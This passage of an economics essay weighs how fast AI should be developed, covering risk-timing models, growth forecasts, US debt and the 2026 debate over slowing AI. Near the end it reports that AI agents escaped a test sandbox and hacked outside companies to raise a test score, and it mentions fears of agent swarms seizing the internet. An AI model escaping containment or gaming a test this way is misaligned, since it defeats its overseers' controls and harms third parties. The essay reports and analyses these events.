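With transition risk, the effect of speed depends on whether developing new technologies quickly makes each one more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the yearly hazard is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time the transition takes, so the total hazard is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

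If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk. This is like drawing balls from an urn that contains a few deadly ones, where the danger depends on how many balls people draw, not how fast. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Rushed safety tests would have this effect. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total risk by 29%.

People can make a ζ above 1 less harmful by taking more care when they move faster, and some precautions cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works equally well whether ten laboratories or twenty are working on viruses, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model exaggerates how many precautions work like sewage monitoring.

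Stopping progress completely would remove transition risk but leave state risk in place forever. The latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Cowen shared the paper in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2025), calling it "self-recommending".

But a safest speed above zero can still be slower than the present one. Suppose that at today's speed the world faces a total state hazard of 0.20 on its way to safety and a total transition hazard of 0.05, with ζ at 2. At *v* times today's speed the sum is

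0.20 ÷ *v* + 0.05 × *v*,

which is lowest at twice today's speed. Swap the two figures and the safest speed is half of today's. The business blog 2PM's *Strategy* took the 2025 paper to mean that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. That doesn't follow unless state risk is the larger part of the danger, and people who fear AI think it's the smaller part.

### The case for adopting slowly

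In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They describe an economy in which each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back.

In their example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. The new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case the harm appears after 20 years on average. The damage is then one to five times what the affected sector produces, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it.

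By Bayes' rule, the estimated chance of harm falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to 3% after 40. Sectors should therefore switch to the new technology gradually, starting with those where the harm would be smallest, and the last should switch after about 40 years. If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

A better technology should spread more slowly only when its harm is larger than its benefit, for two reasons. The harm grows with the technology's abilities, so a disaster would be worse. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. In sectors where the harm is smaller than the benefit, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

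In Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, the 18-year wait before any sector should switch also depends on the new technology starting out no better than the old one. If it started out 20% better, the first sectors should switch after about three years, although the last would still wait about 35. AI already does some work far more cheaply than people, so the 18-year wait is a poor guide to when AI should be adopted for that work.

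Two other assumptions matter more for Cowen's argument. Acemoglu and Lensman treat the old technology as safe, so waiting exposes nobody to other dangers. They also assume that society learns about the new technology's harm as time passes, even if nobody uses it.

In Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Cowen welcomed an early draft of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper as a clear account of what a case for slowing AI would need. He replied that early, selective use might teach people about the dangers, that rival countries might have worse values and safety procedures, and that a central regulator might make AI riskier, for instance by pushing development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor. Acemoglu and Lensman accept the point about learning as a question for later work.

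Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, developed that point into a model. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) assumes that harm shows up only when people use AI, and more reliably the more they use it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and may do harm of 3 in each, and that people value both periods equally. Without learning, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below a third. If they can learn from use and then withdraw it, they should adopt it fully at once if the chance is below a half, because seeing harm in the first period would let them avoid it in the second.

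If they can't withdraw AI after adopting it, they should again be cautious. At a one-in-three chance of harm, they should adopt it at half scale in the first period, and fully only if the chance is 20% or less. Gans was thinking mainly of harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can notice and correct. His argument for speed also applies to smaller failures that come before a larger one and warn of it, but not to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

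### Bostrom's patient

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper ranked safety far above speed. In February 2026 he returned to the question from the point of view of people already alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die without an operation, but whom the operation could kill at once. *Superintelligence* here means AI far more capable than people, and Bostrom expects it to cure ageing if it goes well.

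He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that they would live another 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is now or never, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which allows a risk of up to 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% comes from excluding the option to wait. Once Bostrom allows delay, he usually finds that people should wait if the risk is high and safety research is making progress, though seldom for more than a few years. A simple rule gives roughly his results. Let *p* be the risk of launching now, *s* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m* the chance each year of dying before the launch. Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as

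*s* × *p* > *m* × (1 − *p*).

The left side is how much a year of research reduces the risk, and the right side is the chance of missing a launch that would have gone well. The table shows how long to wait if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, depending on which losses from waiting are counted.

| Cost of waiting | Rate per year | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, at Bostrom's constant rate | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
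| Deaths, at today's actual rate | 0.75% | 7% | 20 years |
| Extinction from other causes, high estimate | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| Extinction from other causes, Stern's figure | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |

Bostrom overstates the harm of short delays by assuming a constant death rate. Having 40 years left on average doesn't mean that one person in 40 dies each year, because most deaths come late in life. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the wait is about twice as long as in his model, though somewhat under 20 years because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

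In the last two rows, the aim is to keep humanity going, so individual deaths no longer count against waiting and only the risk of extinction does. Even these rows favour speed too much, because they are based on the assumption that a successful launch would end all other extinction risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people should accept a higher one.

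Bostrom suggests developing an AI system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, and to slow down again after they have solved the easier problems. The plan depends on being able to study the system safely in a laboratory. If it could escape during the pause, much of the danger would come before its release.

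He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers, computing power might pile up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ended, or a temporary halt might become permanent. Several of these resemble Cowen's objections to Acemoglu and Lensman. Cowen posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, a long-time admirer of Bostrom, was appalled by Bostrom's paper, even though at 58 he is among the people who would lose most from a long delay. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations, which Bostrom had done more than almost anyone to make people consider. He adds that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of extinction in 2030 for the prospect of living to a thousand, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid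 majority of the world's population.

His point about preferences is strong. Bostrom allows for people who care less about the later years of a very long life, but not for people who mind the end of humanity more than their own deaths. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that his viewpoint was the correct one. He had planned a matching analysis for people who want to minimise existential risk, but wrote in an opening note to the paper that it "might never get done".

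Cowen gives future people full weight, so the rows about extinction fit his ethics better than the rows about individual deaths.

### The facts that would settle it

Much of the disagreement between these models is about how dangerous the world is without advanced AI. Cowen's own remarks imply very different estimates of that annual risk. His half-joking horizon of 800 years implies about 0.125% a year, while a 10% chance of collapse in a thousand years implies only about 0.01%. A ten-year delay would add about 1.2 percentage points of risk on the first figure and 0.1 on the second. So he is right that standing still carries risk, but his own numbers suggest that a ten-year delay would not be very dangerous.

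The delay does even less harm if AI would remove only part of that risk. Suppose launching AI now carries a 10% risk of extinction. If other dangers amount to 0.1% a year and AI would halve them, a ten-year delay makes humanity safer as long as it brings the risk from AI below about 9.5%. If other dangers amount to 1% a year and AI would end them all, the delay has to bring the risk from AI below 0.5%. It is especially hard to see how AI would remove the danger of nuclear war. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could help countries avoid war, but he also warns that slightly weaker systems could spread bioweapons or set off a war before it arrives.

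The break-ins during the 2026 security tests offer a little evidence about whether researchers would learn enough during a delay. Researchers learned things from them that they could not have learned from the less capable models of 2023, which counts against a long halt at an early stage. But they found the problem without releasing the models to millions of people, which suggests that much of the learning Gans wants from adoption could come from testing before release.

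## How much growth AI would add

Since 2024, Cowen has forecast that AI will raise American growth by about half a percentage point a year. He gave Patel that figure in an interview recorded in 2024 and published in January 2025, and repeated it in his May 2026 keynote. The models improved greatly in between. According to figures Jones cites, the best AI in June 2024 had a 50% chance of completing a software project that takes a person 11 minutes. By mid-2026, the best AI had the same chance of completing one that takes a person 12 hours.

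Cowen didn't raise his forecast, because he thinks growth is limited by the people and institutions that have to use AI rather than by the quality of AI. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he called half a point "very much a guess" and wrote that none of his reasoning rested on pessimism about the models.

### The slow half of the economy

Cowen told Patel that government consumption is about 18% of the American economy, health care almost 20% and education 6–7%. With non-profits, he said, the total reaches half. He expects these organisations to use AI badly, and thinks better ones would take about 30 years to replace them. Lichtenberg reports that in the May keynote Cowen put these slow sectors at 40–50% of the economy. Even that may be too high, because the categories overlap. Public schools count as both government and education, and many hospitals are non-profits.

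Sectors with slow productivity growth also tend to take up a growing share of the economy, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. When factories become more productive, they can pay higher wages, so barbershops have to raise wages too or lose barbers to factory jobs. Haircuts then become more expensive relative to factory goods, and people spend more of their income on them.

Patel objected that AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many workers. Cowen answered that, more generally, if intelligence becomes plentiful, growth depends on whatever is still scarce, such as energy or regulators' time. Economists call these limits *bottlenecks*. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes his remark to The Economist that the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you".

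Cowen's clearest example is medicine. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs but regulators approve drugs at the old pace, patients gain little. He also pointed out to Patel that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, though the knowledge needed to supply it isn't scarce.

Patel replied that China had grown by 10% a year for decades. Cowen said it had started from an income of about $200 a head. Poor countries can grow fast by copying richer ones, which America can't do. But China had plenty of bad institutions too, so its record shows that people can overcome bottlenecks quickly when they have enough to gain.

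Slow growth in half the economy cannot by itself explain a forecast as low as Cowen's. Suppose one half keeps growing at 2% a year while the other speeds up to 10%. Overall growth jumps to 6%, then falls because the fast half's products get cheaper and make up a shrinking share of spending. If people don't easily replace one half's products with the other's (an elasticity of substitution of one half, the value Jones uses), growth drops to 4.6% after ten years and 2.8% after thirty, but still averages about 4% over those thirty years. For the average to be only 2.5%, the fast half would have to grow at about 3.1%.

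Cowen's argument therefore requires tight bottlenecks in software firms, banks and shops as well as in universities. He told Sana that managers find it hard to tell a 40-year-old that everything about the job will change, and that few people know how to build AI into a business. He expects AI to take over most call-centre work within ten years, but call centres are a tiny part of the economy. These are good reasons to expect a slow start, but less convincing reasons to expect thirty years of growth barely above normal, especially in industries where new firms can undercut old ones.

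Sana also asked what would change Cowen's mind. He said he would raise his estimate immediately if he saw inefficient institutions working as hard as they could to adopt AI, which he thinks highly unlikely. The test is clear, but under it no new model, however capable, would count against his forecast until institutions used it.

### The 1990s boom and Acemoglu's estimate

Cowen argues that half a point is possible because, he says, basic software and better inventory management raised productivity growth by about that much from 1995 to 1998. Reason (2026) gives a higher figure, with productivity growing about one point faster than its long-run trend from 1995 to 2005. Diane Coyle, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, credits broadband with about one point of growth in the late 1990s. Cowen accepts that AI is much better than the software of that time, so the precedent could easily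 support a higher forecast than his.

In July 2026 he raised the precedent with Daron Acemoglu, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). Acemoglu replied that companies had spent the previous 20 years making the investments behind that boom, and that productivity growth over the whole period was nothing special. The TFP figures support him. Growth was 0.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 and 1.5% in the following decade, so the boom raised the average for all 32 years by only about 0.3 percentage points.

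Acemoglu had published a much lower forecast than Cowen's in 2024, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. His method was to multiply two numbers:

gain in TFP = share of the economy affected × average cost saving.

Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6% of GDP and cut their cost by about 14%. That would raise productivity by about 0.66% in total, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

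Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek had been more optimistic still in 2023. Their projection, listed in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), assumes that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that they account for about 60% of the wage bill. That gives a gain of 18% over ten years, 27 times Acemoglu's. In another version, faster innovation adds another percentage point a year.

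The wide gap between the estimates shows how little anyone knew about the inputs. The simple formula also leaves out AI's effect on research, where Cowen expects the most important gains.

Acemoglu told Cowen that he would now revise his numbers upward, "but not radically". The models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications that ordinary businesses need had developed slowly. He thought AI agents might speed that up, perhaps by giving small firms off-the-shelf programs within two or three years, and said this would be a game-changer. The possibility that AI could help firms adopt it is the best reason to doubt Cowen's comparison with electricity, because a generator could not help a factory owner work out how to rearrange the factory.

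Cowen pressed Acemoglu on whether we could at least expect half a point of productivity growth. Acemoglu said it would be "an amazing thing" but would not predict it. He expected one or two years of very rapid growth within an otherwise ordinary decade.

### Jones's weak links

Jones's 2026 article for the Journal of Economic Perspectives contains a simple model of bottlenecks, which he calls "weak links". Divide the economy into tasks that are easy to automate and tasks that are hard, and let *s* be the easy tasks' share of GDP. If *E* and *H* are the output of easy and hard tasks as multiples of today's, total output as a multiple of today's is

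*Y* = 1 / (*s*/*E* + (1 − *s*)/*H*).

Now let AI do the easy tasks without limit. *E* becomes infinite, so *s*/*E* vanishes. If the hard tasks stay as they are, *H* is 1 and

*Y* = 1 / (1 − *s*).

Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that free and unlimited software would make Americans only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of GDP. The table applies the formula to larger shares. The last column spreads each gain over thirty years in an economy that would otherwise grow at 2%.

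| Share of the economy AI fully automates | Gain in output | Average growth over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2.1% |
| 14% | 16% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 33% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 4.4% |
| 75% | 300% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 900% | 10.1% |

Cowen's forecast matches the second row, where AI automates work worth only 14% of GDP in thirty years. That seems low for someone who thinks AI has already transformed coding and will outcompete many lawyers and consultants. But full automation is a demanding standard. If people still have to check the work, sign it or explain it to a client, those tasks become the new weak links.

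Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written by the journal's managing editor, reports another of Jones's illustrations. In it, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. Under the formula for unlimited output, GDP would double. The same model gives 19% if the output of the automated half rises by only about 47%. The effect on GDP therefore depends heavily on whether AI merely takes over a task or makes its results almost free.

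The formula also ignores the way automation can speed up research, which leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, add that feedback. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead starts to improve like the computer industry, growth explodes, with incomes becoming infinite around 2060. (An infinite income is a sign that the model has stopped describing anything real, but growth would be extraordinary well before then.)

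The first case puts output just 4% above its old trend by 2040. Coey (2026) contrasts this figure with the expectations of AI researchers in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Cowen is more optimistic than the first case, since his half point would make output about 7% higher by then. In the second case, growth is 13% in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), because he thinks automation will come sooner.

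Jones and Tonetti's numbers depend on what they call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when. This is a reasonable method for a first attempt, but the historical pattern the slow case relies on is far from certain.

Jones thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% if AI removes nearly all the weak links. (He has been on leave at Anthropic since the end of June 2026. The company approached him after he had finished the article.) He also points out that long-run growth stayed at about 2% through the arrival of electricity, engines and computers, perhaps because it would have slowed without them. AI could likewise leave incomes much higher than they would otherwise be without ever raising the observed growth rate, which would make Cowen's forecast very hard to test.

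### Forecasts of 10% and more

Many people who build AI expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, who suggested 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggested 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100% a year.

Standard theory allows this. Normally, extra machines add less and less to output because there are too few workers to run them. If machines can do every job, that limit disappears and output rises in step with the stock of machines, or capital. Growth is then

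saving rate × yearly output per dollar of capital − yearly wear and tear.

An economy that saves 25% of its output, produces 33 cents a year from each dollar of capital and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year grows about 3% a year. If better technology doubles the output of each dollar of capital, growth rises to nearly 12%. None of these numbers looks outlandish, which is why Moll and Imas warn that it is easy to write down a model with explosive growth.

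They doubt it will happen because several conditions would all have to be met. Automation would have to spread quickly across the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce and have enough income to buy it all, and firms would have to invest enough to make it. AI would also have to automate research without helping hackers destroy much of the gain. Cowen's cost disease makes the spending condition hard to meet, since people who can get software for almost nothing will spend their money on nurses and houses.

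*AI and explosive growth redux*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds far fewer obstacles, with growth able to pass 20% when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. Jones's formula gives a total gain of 43% for the same share. If that gain arrived over thirty years, it would add about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth, but if it arrived over two, growth would be about 20% a year. Much of the dispute is therefore about the speed of automation as well as its extent.

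Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. The table shows how rich people would be by then under each of the main forecasts, assuming that the forecast rate holds throughout and that growth without AI would be 2%.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Income after 15 years (today = 100) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2% | 135 | The long-run trend continues |
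| Acemoglu in 2024 | about 2.1% | 137 | AI cuts costs in a small share of tasks |
| Cowen | 2.5% | 145 | Institutions adapt slowly |
| Aghion and Bunel | about 2.7% | 149 | Acemoglu's formula with larger inputs |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 180–208 | Great capabilities, gradual adoption |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 418–814 | AI speeds up most work and research |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 5,119 | AI automates research and then industry |

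The exercise is a good defence against careless exaggeration. But people's sense of what is plausible comes from living in an economy that grew by 2% a year, so it is weak evidence against a real break with the past. Moll and Imas call their 4–5% figure a baseline rather than a forecast, and say the uncertainty is enormous.

Moll has bet that American GDP per person will not rise by 15% in any year up to 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Arnold Kling interpreted the odds as four to one against such a rise. At those odds, someone taking the other side would break even on average only if the chance of the rise were at least 20%. The article also gives Gad Levanon's forecast of 3–4% growth a year through 2031, if there is no recession.

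Like Cowen, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities, which they expect to keep improving quickly. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If so, success in mathematics and coding is a poor guide to how soon AI can run a hospital department.

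But they also want to reform institutions and make society more resilient to AI's dangers, while Cowen mostly takes slow institutions as given when he makes forecasts. If he is right about bottlenecks, faster drug approval could do more for growth than another generation of AI models.

### What the economy shows so far

By the middle of 2026, AI had had little visible effect on national economic statistics. When Sana's founder, Joel Hellermark, asked why, Cowen said that workers were taking much of the gain as leisure. An employee who finishes a memo hours early with AI and relaxes for the rest of the morning is better off, but measured productivity doesn't change because the official hours and the output are the same.

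Fortune (2026) reported in July that BNP Paribas expected the American economy to grow by 2.6% in 2026 and thought the construction of AI data centres was boosting growth more than expected. The figure is close to Cowen's 2.5%, but it doesn't confirm his forecast, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside makes anyone more productive. Such spending also raises growth only while it keeps increasing. If it rose by 1% of GDP in one year and then stayed level, it would add at most one percentage point to growth that year (less if the chips were imported) and nothing the next.

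Official forecasters so far expect AI to add little to growth. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the American government's budget projections, assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity over the coming decade.

Even if Cowen is right, economists will need many years of data to confirm it. If productivity growth typically differs from its trend by one percentage point in any year, an increase of half a point will be clear only after about 16 years. Growth of 10% or more would be obvious almost at once, so economists will be able to test the insiders' forecasts much sooner than his.

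### Would half a point fix the debt?

Cowen told the May audience that with growth of 2.5% the debt would converge "to a manageable level" instead of exploding. The standard formula for checking this is

change in debt = (*r* − *g*) × debt + primary deficit,

where debt and the deficit are shares of GDP, *r* is the interest rate on the debt and *g* is the growth rate. The primary deficit is what the government borrows before paying any interest.

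The debt reached 100% of GDP in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and interest cost $88 billion a month. (Cowen's figure of $39 trillion is somewhat larger because it includes money that parts of the government owe one another.) With debt at 100% of GDP, an extra half point of growth is worth about 0.5% of GDP a year. The Center for American Progress puts projected primary deficits at about 3% of GDP indefinitely, so the growth Cowen forecasts would directly offset only about a sixth of them.

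Suppose that without AI the interest rate would equal the growth rate. A primary deficit of 3% of GDP would then raise debt by three percentage points of GDP every year. With half a point more growth, debt would eventually level off where 0.5% of it equals the primary deficit, at 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600% of GDP. Cowen would be right that debt "converges", but few people would call that level manageable.

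Cowen's case is stronger if the government saves the extra tax revenue from growth. Tax revenue rises with GDP, so if Congress spent only what it would have spent without AI, the primary deficit would gradually disappear. The table assumes that taxes are 18% of GDP and that non-interest spending starts at 21%.

| Assumption | Debt after 30 years | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| No extra growth | 190% of GDP | rising |
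| Half a point more growth, same primary deficit | about 170% | rising |
| Half a point more growth, none of it spent | about 130% | slowly falling |
| The same, but interest rates also rise by half a point | about 145% | roughly level |

The third row supports Cowen, but its result depends on strict control of government spending for thirty years. That would be difficult because American state pensions are partly tied to wages, so they rise with growth, as does the pay of teachers and soldiers.

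The last row matters because faster growth may also raise interest rates. In the formula that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used, with *γ* at 1, half a point of extra growth raises the real rate by half a point, which cancels the direct benefit. Cowen's answer is that investors might accept lower rates if AI made the debt safer. A Marginal Revolution post excerpted in Society Speaks' *Will AI save the U.S. fiscal situation?* (2026) gives an estimate that even a tenth of a point of extra growth could lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points, if markets fully priced it in. But with a lasting primary deficit of 3%, the debt would still head for about 250% of GDP, even with both that fall in yields and Cowen's half point of growth.

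More detailed studies are also less hopeful than Cowen. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, told Fortune that AI was unlikely to be a "free, infinite money tree". The Budget Lab modelled productivity growth of 2.5% a year. This is a bigger boost than Cowen's if he means total GDP, because a growing workforce also adds to GDP. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), the debt would level off as a share of the economy if AI caused no mass unemployment, but at a higher level than today's. Large job losses would make the improvement smaller.

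Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) found in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* that a once-in-a-generation productivity boom could cut deficits by about 5% of GDP by 2036. Bove (2026) puts the saving at $2.2 trillion. But side effects of AI could cancel more than half of the saving. For example, if people live longer, the government would pay for more years of pensions and medical care.

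This side effect is a particular problem for Cowen, because longer lives are the best part of his case for AI. He told Sana that health care could grow to 30–40% of GDP. If it rose from 20% to 30% and the government paid for half of the increase, public spending would rise by 5% of GDP, more than the roughly 3% that thirty years of frozen spending plans would save in the table's third row. The debt would not shrink, even though people might gladly pay for the extra years of life.

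In January 2026 Cowen had been more pessimistic about the debt. According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with him, he expected the United States to reduce it through inflation of about 7% over the next decade, and he saw leadership in AI as the only meaningful offset. Inflation five points above what lenders had expected would at first wipe out debt worth about 5% of GDP a year, ten times the direct effect of his growth forecast. That effect would fade as the government replaced old debt at higher interest rates. If Cowen still expects that inflation, much of the debt relief he attributes to AI would come from lenders' losses.

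### What a modest forecast does to his argument

Cowen's low forecast weakens his claim that caution is expensive. If AI adds only half a percentage point to annual growth, a short delay reduces measured income only slightly. The loss may be even smaller if the main obstacle is adoption, because businesses need years to make use of the models they already have.

Faster growth would increase AI's benefits, but probably its dangers too. In Jones's model of whether to adopt AI, with *γ* at 2, extra growth of half a percentage point justified an extinction risk of 0.8%, and growth of 10% justified 4.9%. Someone who switches from Cowen's forecast to Amodei's should therefore favor AI more only if they think the danger rises less than sixfold.

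Cowen also can't assume that an AI with so little effect on growth would be too weak to do great harm. He expects powerful models and slow institutions, and slow institutions hold back benefits more than harms, since a new drug has to go through years of trials while a cyberattack doesn't. Jones notes that when a chain depends on its weakest link, damaging one link can do great harm, as when someone uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. AI could therefore add only as much growth as Cowen expects and still bring much of the danger his critics fear. Bottlenecks would give some protection against an AI that tried to take over, since it would need power stations, factories and probably people's help.

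Cowen's best answer is that an extra half a percentage point of growth a year compounds. After forty years, incomes would be about 22% higher than without it. Starting from today's GDP of about $85,000 per person, that is an extra $40,000 per person a year, in today's money. The gains over the forty years would add up to about seven and a half years of today's income. He also told Patel that growth during the Industrial Revolution was typically only about 1.5% a year, which was enough to transform the world because it lasted so long.

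How much growth AI would add depends on how long the boost lasts. If it faded after ten years, as the 1990s boom did, incomes would end up only 5% higher than they would have been without it. In Jones's model, the boost lasts only if AI keeps taking over new tasks, instead of just getting better at the ones it already does. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, their TFP growth between then and 2023 would have been 87% lower.

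## What a delay would cost, and the 2026 dispute over slowing down

In March 2026 Cowen argued against governments slowing AI down in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, a column for The Free Press. The reason given in the subheading is that a government may be tempted to do so, but "our enemies won't".

Cowen ended the column with a warning about the United States, in a passage he reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race*. He worried less about AI companies than about the government with the most powerful AI becoming "the bad guy". He gave the Vietnam War as an example and thought the United States might behave worse if nothing constrained it. He wanted faster technology and careful military procurement, along with some of the anti-war scepticism of the 1960s and 1970s.

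This complicates his 2023 essay, where American dominance was his main hope for safety. If a country behaves worse when nobody can check it, a bigger lead is not always better, and a delay that narrows America's lead without erasing it may do little harm. But the same worry is a reason to distrust measures to slow AI, because Washington would control them. The closing passage leaves open which of these matters more.

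By August, Cowen doubted that anything could slow AI much. He pointed out in The Free Press that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst, and he expected AI to survive bankruptcies in the same way. This argument works well for a financial crash, which leaves the models and researchers in place, but less well for a deliberate limit on AI. Cowen did acknowledge that politics would affect the exact speed of AI's progress.

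It is unclear whether Cowen has replied to the slowdown proposals of that autumn. EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) reports that in a post of 22 October he favoured light regulation for now because "overregulation will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". In *AI is about to expose you*, Cowen (2026) wrote about what people's use of AI reveals about their character. Neither of his pieces is about slowing AI, so they don't show what he thinks of the proposals.

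### From an employees' letter to a speed limit

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its training.

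A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported that the signatories wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

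Cowen's answer of "Not much" is an argument for this letter. If there is no way to slow AI development and the world may one day need one, somebody has to create it beforehand. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues, roughly, that without groundwork, companies and governments will be unable to coordinate or will have to do it by much worse means. Cowen could fairly reply that governments tend to use the powers they have.

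In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic went beyond asking for tools and argued for slowing down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. The second was the OpenAI incident, which alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

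He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that those countries then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous training. The law would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI. After finishing a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a complete pause, which he thought neither feasible nor desirable.

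Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily, but its own waiting period is only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

### Why many people distrust the plan

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked Anthropic in June when it asked its rivals to slow down. Outlook Business quotes his complaint that Anthropic compares AI to nuclear weapons and then races ahead anyway: "you want the government to save us from... you". Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that he later called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, usually at the expense of smaller competitors.

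People who want stricter regulation have a similar suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that a race costing billions might not be a good sales pitch.

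Anthropic may well gain from the plan. If every company waits 90 days after each big advance, the leader keeps its lead and everyone saves money. That is a reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that waiting is a mistake. The waiting period is also unlikely to crush small competitors, because it applies only to the strongest new models, which they don't have. The costs of testing and audits are more likely to burden them.

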